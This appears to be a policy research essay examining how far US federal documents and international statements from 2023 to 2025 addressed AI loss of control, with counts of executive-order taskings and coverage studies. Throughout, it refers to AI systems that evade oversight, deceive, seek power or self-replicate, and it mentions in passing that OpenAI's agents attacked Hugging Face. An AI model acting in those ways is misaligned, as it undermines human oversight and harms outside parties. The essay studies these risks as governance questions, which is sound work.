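Gladstone relied mainly on interviews. Over more than a year, its staff spoke to over 200 people, including executives at leading AI companies, cybersecurity researchers, weapons experts and national security officials, according to Egan's CNN report, *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Interviews on this scale are a good way to learn what well-placed people fear, especially when they will not say it publicly, but a poor way to estimate how likely those fears are to come true. The findings also depend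 heavily on whom a firm chooses to interview, and Gladstone already believed that the danger was serious.

The report describes loss of control far more explicitly than any clause in Biden's order or memorandum. According to VentureBeat, its description includes AI systems that avoid being shut off, deceive people and seek power. Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* quotes the report's finding of a "clear and urgent need" for the government to intervene. The White House had advised almost the opposite in 2016.

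Claims Journal (2024) sets out the recommendations, which were to follow in sequence:

1. Put interim safeguards in place, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI.
2. Use the time gained to build basic oversight and strengthen the government's own capacity.
3. Create a legal regime for AI development and use, with a new regulatory agency to protect it.
4. Extend that regime to other countries.

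The controls were to overlap so that if one failed, the result would not be disastrous. Overlapping controls make sense if nobody knows which safeguard will work against an uncontrollable system, but they are expensive and require Congress to act.

A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. The contract is therefore good evidence that part of the government wanted to study loss of control in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but not that the administration accepted what Gladstone told it.

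Outside experts had mixed reactions to the report. The computer scientist David Bader told TheStreet that there was "a lot of hype" but also many real threats, and he thought the plan was good. The report proposed outlawing the training of models above a set amount of computing power. Gregory Allen of CSIS told TIME that the government was very unlikely to adopt this proposal, because existing policy used such thresholds to trigger extra scrutiny, not bans.

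Allen was right about the ban, and the United States has no new AI regulator of the sort Gladstone wanted. Some later measures, most obviously the diffusion rule of January 2025, resemble the early steps, but this does not show that officials were following Gladstone's advice, because the government had restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, before Gladstone wrote its report. The report was meant to inform the State Department's decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. TIME asked the department whether it had done so and received no response.

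## How did officials describe the danger, at home and in international statements?

In their main speeches on AI, Biden administration officials mostly warned that people might misuse the technology or that it might treat people unfairly, and they hardly mentioned AI escaping human control. Some international statements that the United States joined were more explicit about that risk. The clearest, which ministers issued in Seoul in May 2024, covers AI that evades human oversight or copies itself without permission.

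### Biden and Harris in 2023

President Biden came closest to discussing loss of control in one sentence, six weeks before he signed Executive Order 14110. In *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, Biden (2023) said that the United States was working with other leaders to make sure "we govern this technology, not the other way around". He did not explain how a technology might govern people. He could have meant a system that takes control, people gradually handing over their decisions to machines, or just the need for regulation. Immediately before this, he had said that AI should not become a weapon of oppression, which is a worry about governments.

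Other governments were blunter at the same meeting. Some leaders spoke specifically about existential risk, according to *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a compilation of the 2023 speeches posted on the forum LessWrong. Its compiler lists Israel and the United Kingdom among those calling for serious global action and describes Malta as completely dismissive.

When Biden signed the order on 30 October, he did not mention models evading human control, although the order's definition of a dangerous model included it. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*, Biden (2023) spoke about hackers, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, deepfakes, privacy, discrimination and jobs. When he talked about deception, he meant fraudsters who clone a voice from a three-second recording, not models that deceive their overseers.

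Biden also made the order sound stronger than it was. He said it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before "allowing them to be used", but Section 4.2 only required companies to submit reports. Someone who heard only the speech would have thought that a model able to escape its developer's control could not be released without government approval.

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London two days later, on the eve of her visit to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-formulated bioweapons as two examples of what people call the existential threats of AI. These are mostly dangers of misuse. Harris did not mention a system that nobody can control, which is what many researchers have in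 mind when they call AI an existential threat.

Harris also applied the word "existential" to harms that were already happening. She asked whether it was not existential for the people concerned when a pensioner loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman's abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a father is wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition, or the public can no longer tell fact from fiction.

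Harris called catastrophic risks profound and said they demanded global action. She defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals. Loss of control would fit within that definition, but the definition did not single it out. She announced AISI in the same speech, so the institute began with a very broad idea of safety.

### How Kelly and Raimondo explained the institute

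A former AISI staff member gives a narrower account of its purpose in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. According to this account, the main hope was that AISI would design and run the tests that companies had promised in their voluntary commitments. Those commitments covered self-replication, so if that is right, AISI had a reason to test for it from the start.

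In a public interview in July 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), AISI director Elizabeth Kelly said the institute exists to advance the science of AI safety through testing, guidance and research. Her examples of danger were synthetic content, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, and she did not mention self-replication. She was there partly to present AISI's new draft guidance on deliberate misuse, so her emphasis is unsurprising.

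Two of Kelly's answers are still relevant to loss of control. She said that even some developers could not explain why their models produced certain outputs, and that new capabilities kept surprising them. People can hardly be sure of controlling a system they understand so poorly, though Kelly did not say so. She also said that AISI would look at any model with a substantial increase in capabilities, however much computing power its developer had used. AISI could therefore have examined a model that was unusually good at acting alone, even if it had used too little computing power to meet the order's reporting threshold.

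Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came closer than her colleagues to describing the danger. In her prepared remarks opening the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024, she said that some experts worried AI "could go off the rails and lead to our extinction". An AI that goes off the rails may not be under anyone's direction. However, she attributed the worry to experts and moved on to workers afraid for their jobs, parents afraid of deepfakes, and national security experts afraid of bioterrorism.

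The first of Raimondo's two principles was that "we cannot release models that will endanger people", and she added that nobody should release a system that could not be certified as safe. No rule required such certification, though one would have been a real barrier to releasing an uncontrollable model. Raimondo acknowledged that AISI was not a regulator.

Raimondo's second principle was that AI should serve people, "not the other way around". The rest of her speech shows that she meant unemployment. She wanted better retraining, and automation that supplements workers instead of replacing them. Her phrase sounds like a demand for human control, as Biden's similar sentence at the United Nations did, so her speech is a good reason not to read too much into his.

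She may have changed the wording slightly when she spoke. Her prepared text said that advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences was neither right nor smart. TIME reported her as saying that advancing AI was the right thing to do, but that doing so as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences was not smart.

### Sullivan and Buchanan on the speed of AI

National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan presented the national security memorandum at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, told an audience of military and intelligence officers that AI differed from earlier technologies in how fast it was developing, how uncertain its future was, and how private companies were leading its development.

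He said some experts thought AI had reached a plateau or soon would, while others expected its capabilities to grow exponentially within the decade, "building on themselves to unlock paths we didn't know existed". He said the government had to be ready for every scenario in that range.

The second scenario resembles the recursive self-improvement described in the 2016 research plan, which had called for work on confinement. Sullivan treated the prospect as a reason to prepare for rapid change, and he stressed the risk that rivals would put AI to use faster than the United States. He also called for tests before release, standards on how systems "might fail in the real world", and effective human oversight of the government's own AI, but he did not mention the memorandum's tests of autonomous behaviour.

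Sullivan also argued that safety would speed up adoption. He said railway safety standards had allowed trains to run faster. Kelly and Raimondo similarly argued that safety creates trust and trust leads people to use AI. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen of CSIS, compared AI to an electric car with a 10% chance of bursting into flames, which few people would buy.

A company has a strong commercial interest in safety when its product could harm its own customers. That interest is weaker for loss of control, where strangers may bear much of the damage. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face was not a customer whose trust OpenAI needed. Harm to outsiders is a common argument for regulation, and Harris had made a version of it in London, where she said that without strong government oversight, some technology companies put profit before the safety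 of communities.

Biden's last speech to the United Nations as president, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (Biden, 2024), came a month before the memorandum and listed only familiar dangers: deepfakes, disinformation, novel pathogens and bioweapons. He added that as AI became more powerful it "must grow more responsive to our collective needs and values". He probably meant the conduct of governments and companies, since he went on to talk about sharing the benefits fairly between countries and not giving dictators "more powerful shackles", though a researcher might read the line as a reference to alignment.

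Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, spoke more freely about timing after he left office. He told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years, quite likely during President Trump's second term. He also considered keeping the US lead essential to national security. So at least one of those closest to the policy took the faster end of Sullivan's range seriously. But his forecast is poor evidence about whether he expected a loss of control.

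### Bletchley and Hiroshima

On the day Harris spoke in London, the United States joined the European Union and 27 other countries, including China, in the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration says that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also refers to serious, even catastrophic, harm that could be deliberate or unintentional.

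That wording separates misuse from loss of control, which the executive order had failed to do two days earlier. The declaration contains little else on the subject. Its signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they agreed to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them and develop policies in their own countries.

The Group of Seven (G7) large democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, the day Biden signed the order. The code came out of talks known as the Hiroshima process, and China, which is not a G7 member, had no part in it. The code lists several risks for companies to consider in their testing, including models that copy themselves or train other models.

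The reference to self-replication came largely from the United States. The July 2023 company commitments had used almost the same words, and an official on the White House press call about the memorandum said the administration had taken those commitments "to the international stage, through the G7 and the Hiroshima process". Kelly also remarked on the similarity between the two texts.

The July commitments did not include the international code's part about training other models. A year later, a related idea appeared in the national security memorandum's list of tests for AISI. It is unclear whether the drafters took it from the code.

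### The Seoul ministerial statement

The statement that ministers adopted on 22 May 2024, at the second summit in the Bletchley series, is the most explicit of these texts. Paragraph 1.4 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognises that severe risks could come from a model's or system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". It gives these examples of how that might happen:

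- getting around safeguards
- manipulation and deception
- "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval or permission

The ministers' paragraph resolves most of the doubts about the order's clause on evasion. It refers to a propensity to evade oversight, which only the model or system being overseen can have, so the model or system itself must be doing the evading. It counts copying only if nobody approved it, which excludes a case where an engineer tells a model to install a second copy of itself. The ministers also wrote of preventing "misuse or misalignment", which distinguishes a person with bad intentions from a model with the wrong goals.

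The word "propensity" matters most because it shows that the ministers also wanted to know what models tend to do, whereas the order, the company commitments and the memorandum's instruction to AISI were all about what models could do. Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers listed capabilities, propensities, safeguards and deployment contexts among the possible criteria for assessing a frontier model. The list includes all three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues later gave.

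The ministers in Seoul also gave unusual prominence to evasion of oversight. It was one of only two kinds of severe risk they described in any detail, along with help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons. They left out offensive cyberattacks, which appear in nearly every American list.

The ministers could refer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution when addressing weapons, but they had no treaty to cite on evasion of oversight. They noted the importance of gathering more evidence about highly autonomous systems and acknowledged "the necessity of preventing" misuse or misalignment by working with developers on safeguards such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight.

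That acknowledgement is the closest any text from this period comes to declaring an aim of keeping AI under human control. It does not specify what a government should do if a developer fails to provide the safeguards, and it contains no instructions for American agencies. It had little visible effect on the US documents that followed. Two months later, NTIA called the danger speculative, and AISI's draft guidance covered only misuse.

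Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the statement, but China did not. The ministers hoped to have proposals on dangerous capabilities and risk thresholds ready before the next summit, in France. That summit took place in February 2025, when Trump was president, and the United States did not sign its main declaration.

### The United Nations resolution and the institutes' network

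The United States also led the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI, which was adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. Sullivan noted in his speech on the memorandum that China co-sponsored it. The resolution covers safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and excludes military AI. It attributes the dangers to improper or malicious design and use, and its example of human oversight is the review of automated decisions. Such review would help someone appealing an automated loan refusal, but it would do little about a system that hides what it is doing.

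In his statement on the United Nations General Assembly resolution, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan (2024) said that the text addressed the priorities of many developing countries, such as building their capacity to use AI. He called protecting human rights critical. Countries took nearly four months to agree on the text.

The network that Raimondo addressed in San Francisco was much smaller. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to cooperate on AI safety science in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Germany and Italy were among them but did not become founding members of the network, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Kenya joined as the final founding member instead. China was in neither group. Kelly had described the network's purpose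 as technical conversation "between trusted allies and partners", and joked that it was to "bring the nerds together".

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and sets out joint work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. It builds on the first Seoul document, the statement of intent, but does not repeat the ministers' passage about evading oversight. The network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) says that advanced systems can be "used and misused, accidentally or intentionally" in ways that are hard to predict, which seems to attribute even accidents to the people using the systems.

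The meeting's agenda was similarly practical. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, lists its subjects as AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, along with the results of a first joint testing exercise. Shared tests for deception or replication were not among the network's first priorities, though its members would have been well placed to develop them later.

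| Text | Did China join? | What it covers on human control |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | No | Models that copy themselves or train other models |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Unintended issues of control |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Yes | Human review of automated decisions |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Evasion of oversight, and replication without permission |
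| Institutes' mission statement, November 2024 | No | No specific mention |

### Why some international texts were more explicit

Joint drafting is one possible explanation. The British government organised the Bletchley summit around the most advanced AI and devoted one of the first day's discussions to loss of control. It then co-chaired the Seoul summit with South Korea. A summit's final text is likely to mention a subject that the host put on the agenda. The ministers at Seoul could also draw on the new interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which discussed loss of control at some length.

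But joint drafting can also make a text vaguer. The United Nations resolution had to satisfy the whole General Assembly, and it does not mention systems that escape control. Some of the explicit wording in international statements was also American in origin, since the G7 took its reference to self-replication from an American document. The Seoul statement does not record which government proposed paragraph 1.4.

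None of these texts was binding, which probably also made it easier to mention a danger as remote as loss of control. A definition in an executive order can decide which companies have to file reports, so its drafters have to consider their legal authority and firms that may dispute the wording. Ministers who "recognize" a risk impose no duty on anyone. This cannot be the whole explanation, because NIST's guidance was also voluntary and left loss of control out.

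The audience and the subject of the meeting seem to explain more. In each case the speaker or drafter chose dangers that the audience could act on. The Seoul summit brought ministers together to discuss frontier AI, and a passage about models evading oversight was well within their remit. The General Assembly wanted to hear about development. Sullivan was addressing officers who would have to use AI, and Raimondo mentioned extinction to people whose job is testing it.

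The contrast between American domestic documents and the international statements is limited. The executive order mentioned evasion of human control two days before the Bletchley Declaration did, and its reporting requirement on self-replication had legal force, which none of the international texts had.

### The Geneva talks

The United States and China held direct talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to them in California the previous November. Sullivan later said that some of the government's top AI experts had met Chinese officials for a "candid and constructive initial conversation". He thought such talks helped each side understand the risks and correct misperceptions, but added that they did not reduce American concern about China's use of AI for repression and misinformation.

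The White House said much the same in its short account at the time. It reported that the two sides had exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

None of these accounts mentions AI systems that evade human control, but the accounts are brief, and the delegations may still have discussed them. Both governments had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's language on control. The talks produced no joint statement. The two presidents later announced only one specific commitment on human control, in November 2024, and it concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons.

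## How much weight did loss of control carry beside other risks?

Loss of control carried much less weight than weapons or cyberattack. In the parts of the order and the memorandum that deal with dangerous AI, three taskings mention a risk from autonomous AI, compared with 19 for biological or chemical weapons and 15 for cyberattack. None of the three was about autonomy alone. Analysts can reasonably disagree about whether three taskings and a clause in a definition amounted to a policy.

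### A count of the taskings

The count covers section 4 of Executive Order 14110, from the text in the Federal Register, and section 3.3 of the 2024 memorandum. Anyone can repeat it with these rules:

- A tasking is a provision that instructs an official or agency to do something. Each roman-numbered instruction, such as 4.4(a)(i), counts once. A lettered paragraph counts once if it has no roman numerals or if they only list details.
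- A tasking counts towards a risk if its own text names the danger or a safeguard against it. Headings, opening words and definitions elsewhere do not count, and neither does a mention that only excludes a risk.
- "Autonomy" covers self-replication, evasion of human control and harmful behaviour that a model carries out by itself.
- A deadline is a fixed number of days, from the signing or from an earlier step.
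- One tasking can count towards several risks.

| Risk | Order: taskings | Order: with deadline | Memorandum: taskings | Memorandum: with deadline | Both: taskings that name only this risk of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical | 11 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Nuclear | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyber | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These are the provisions behind the figures:

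| Risk | Order, section 4 | Memorandum, section 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical | 4.1(a)(i), 4.1(b), 4.2(a)(i), 4.4(a)(i)–(ii), 4.4(b)(i)–(iv), 4.7(a)–(b) | (c), (e)(i)–(ii), (g)(i)–(v) |
| Nuclear | 4.1(b), 4.4(a)(i), 4.7(a)–(b) | (f)(iii) |
| Cyber | 4.1(a)(i), 4.2(a)(i), 4.2(c)(i), 4.2(c)(iii), 4.2(d), 4.3(a)(i)–(ii), 4.3(b)(ii)–(iii), 4.7(a) | (c), (e)(i)–(ii), (f)(ii), (h)(ii) |
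| Autonomy | 4.2(a)(i) | (c), (e)(i) |

The hardest provision to classify is section 4.7(a), which required officials to write guidelines for checking whether federal data could help someone develop "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities". The count includes it under cyber risk, and also including it under autonomy would raise the order's autonomy figure from one to two. The cyber total also includes two taskings about using AI to find flaws in the government's own software, which is a defensive use of AI. Without them, the order would still have eight cyber taskings.

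The choice to ignore definitions matters more. Several taskings concern "dual-use foundation models", a term whose definition mentions weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control. If every tasking that uses the term counted towards all three risks, autonomy would rise from 3 to 10, biological or chemical risks from 19 to 23, and cyber from 15 to 20. Autonomy would still come last of the three, but with half as many taskings as cyber instead of a fifth. The higher figures are more suitable if the definition mattered in practice, while the lower ones better reflect what an official would have seen in the instruction itself.

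Deadlines do little to distinguish loss of control from other risks. Two of the three autonomy taskings had one, and the third, section 3.3(c) of the memorandum, called for a lasting ability to test models but set no deadline for any risk.

The number of taskings doesn't measure how much work or money each one involved, whether agencies carried them out, or how worried the drafters were. Counting them also gives more weight to dangers that governments already know how to regulate. Four of the executive order's 11 biological taskings are about screening purchases of synthetic nucleic acids, such as DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. The companies that sell them can check what customers buy. AI self-replication has no equally obvious supplier, so the drafters had fewer instructions to give.

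A tasking can also reduce a risk it does not mention. Section 4.2(d) called for rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their foreign customers' identities. The rules were meant to stop hackers, but they could also make it harder for a model to rent a server under a false name.

### Federal documents in the AGORA collection

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents from the AGORA collection whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents include bills as well as laws, orders and agency guidance.

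A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 risks. A score of 1 meant the document didn't mention the risk, and a 2 meant it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures. A 3, or "good coverage", required explicit measures, typically in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Mentions with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 73 (22%) |
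| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 (26%) |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 (33%) |
| Cyberattack, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 (43%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 (43%) |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9% | 16 (25%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 6% | 10 (26%) |

The last row is the closest to active loss of control. Its definition includes systems that use deception to seek power or that spread copies of themselves. Only ten documents in six years gave this risk good coverage, and about three times as many mentioned cyberattack and weapons. The row on human agency is closer to passive loss of control, since it includes people handing key decisions to AI.

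The row on dangerous capabilities makes the comparison less clear. It covers deception and self-proliferation, but also weapons development and hacking, whether the danger comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a fault. The order's evasion clause could fit there at least as well as in the last row. The last row's count of 38 may therefore leave out some documents about abilities that could lead to loss of control, while the 123 under dangerous capabilities certainly include many about other things.

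The study's appendix also swaps the definitions of two risks, fraud and weapons. This is probably just a printing error, but if the language model used the swapped definitions, the figure for cyberattack and weapons would be 160 instead of 112, widening the gap.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers chose the project's language model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a method they then applied to more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the scoring tends to count a risk as covered when a document only uses the language of governance. According to its *MIT AI Governance Map*, a systematic validation study is still under way. If the bias affects all risks alike, the ranking should be more reliable than the exact numbers.

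The figures are also a poor basis for judging the Biden administration, because they span parts of three presidential terms and count a bill that never became law as much as Executive Order 14110. Hung and colleagues acknowledge the problem of equal weights. Their results agree with the count of taskings on the direction of the gap but are of little use for estimating its size under Biden.

### Documents from companies and other governments

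In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 14 from the United States and 30 from China. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by risk and by approach to governance.

The researchers adapted AGORA's list of categories but had to add one for "dangerous capabilities", which covers weapons, hacking, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication. Two of them independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, then settled their differences by discussion. They did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders.

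One comparison of Chinese and American concerns about AI found moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities. It found some evidence of Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human control, but American documents discussed these far more widely. Its American source for this is Biden's executive order on AI.

American documents may say more about autonomy than Chinese ones and still say little about it compared with other risks. Siddiqui and colleagues did not publish a separate count of passages on autonomy, so their study cannot show how much weight it carried in the American documents.

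The American sample also mixes government and company documents. Nine of the 14 came from the executive branch and supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order. Three technical papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supplied another 22. The concerns in the two groups sometimes differed. For instance, concern about AI's powers of persuasion appeared in the companies' documents but not in the order.

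A forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, suggests that companies have gone further than governments on control. It scores 21 laws, frameworks, declarations and company policies from 0 (no mention) to 3 (specific provisions with enforcement). Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies each scored 2.3 on "alignment and control", compared with 1.3 for the European Union's AI Act. The scores are one person's judgements. The company policies are also voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them.

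Alignment and control had the highest average score of the post's eight groups of risks, at 1.04, while security and conflict averaged 0.73. This reverses the order in the federal documents, probably because the post's sample included several policies that AI companies wrote about their own most advanced models. But monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals, scored close to zero across all 21 documents.

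Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by technical and policy leaders, rather than official texts, for *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Experts in both the United States and China were worried about AI systems escaping human control. Their statements show that federal drafters could have known about this concern, but not that they shared it.

### The case that it was already policy

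Biden's order used weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control as examples of serious risk in its definition of a dangerous model. It could have used fraud or disinformation instead, so the selection reflects a judgment about which dangers matter. The definition does not rank evasion below the other two examples.

The order also gave part of this concern legal force by requiring developers to hand over any test results they had on four subjects, including self-replication. Discrimination received far more space in the order but was not one of the four. On this view, the number of mentions is a poor guide to importance, because one compulsory report can matter more than several studies.

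The memorandum's best evidence on this question is section 3.3(b), where the Biden administration declared it US policy to pursue new tools for dealing with the challenges posed by AI, including reliable tests of a model's "applicability to harmful tasks". Section 3.3(e) introduces AISI's tests, including those of autonomous behaviour, as "consistent with these goals". Testing for dangerous autonomy was therefore a way of carrying out declared policy.

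Siddiqui and colleagues lean towards this reading, since they treat the order as good evidence that the United States was concerned about autonomy and evasion. The Congressional Research Service does too, since it describes Biden's approach as one of AI safety, which it takes to include aligning models with human values. The law firm Covington told its readers that AISI's tests "must assess" autonomy along with the other risks. But none of the three claims that keeping AI under human control was itself a declared aim.

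The argument from section 3.3(b) is incomplete because the section makes pursuing tests a policy but leaves open what the government wanted to do with the results. An administration can sincerely want to know whether a model could escape without having decided that no such model should be released.

### The case that the government was only watching

For other dangers, the order went beyond gathering information. Under section 4.4(b)(iii), agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require, as a condition of funding, that recipients buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed the screening framework. Section 4.4(a)(i) called for recommendations from the Department of Homeland Security on regulating or overseeing models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Section 4.6(b) called for regulatory recommendations from the Commerce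 Department on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. By definition, these could include models that permit the evasion of human control, but the instruction did not mention that danger.

Section 4.7 of the order shows a similar difference within a single provision. It required the guidelines on releasing federal data to cover both weapons and autonomous hacking. But when agencies reviewed their data under section 4.7(b), they had to take steps only against dangers involving weapons.

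On this view, a government that asks to be told about a danger, but sets no objective, threshold or required response, has put the danger on a watch list. Shaw's observation that the memorandum placed no obligations on private firms supports this reading, as does the Future of Life Institute's call for compulsory safety requirements in its response to the memorandum. Wang and colleagues similarly complained that the White House had set up no way of monitoring the 2023 company commitments.

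Hung and colleagues use the term "symbolic governance" for the general pattern in which documents acknowledge a risk without turning it into enforceable terms. They add that a document's length and detail cannot prove that this happened, because brevity may also be a deliberate way to keep rules flexible.

One weakness of this reading is that the order's reporting requirement and AISI's tests set no threshold for dangerous biological or cyber abilities either. A company that reported a model able to help someone make a biological weapon was as free to release it as a company whose model could replicate itself. If the lack of a required response means that the government was only watching for loss of control, then under these provisions it was only watching for weapons too. The reading is strongest where the order did act on other dangers, as it did with nucleic acids.

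It also undervalues compulsory reporting. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* gives a score of 1 to a risk that appears only in a preamble or a statement of principles, and 2 to a risk covered by specific requirements. The order's duty to report tests of self-replication would probably score at least 2, because it required specific companies to give the government specific information.

### The complaint that speculative risks got too much room

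Other critics thought that Washington was paying too much attention to hypothetical dangers. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Bader similarly remarked on "a lot of hype" in the Gladstone report. Both men were talking about the wider debate, not the clauses on evasion or autonomy.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* argues more specifically that attention goes to risks that AI companies can handle with tools they already have, such as red-teaming, while harm to workers and the economy gets hardly any. Its economic group averaged 0.30, the lowest of its eight groups. Hung and colleagues found similar neglect in federal documents, of which 36 mention rising inequality or worse jobs but only seven cover it well.

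Loss of control was covered about as poorly as these subjects, with 38 mentions and ten cases of good coverage, so the figures do not suggest that it crowded them out. The count of taskings supports the same conclusion, since every provision in section 4 of the order and section 3.3 of the memorandum that mentions autonomy also covers biological and cyber risks.

The complaint applies more to biological weapons, which received 10 taskings of their own even though the evidence NIST cited in July 2024 was also weak. A supporter of the order could answer that one successful attack might kill a great many people, so the government should prepare before it has strong evidence. That reasoning would also have justified doing more about loss of control.
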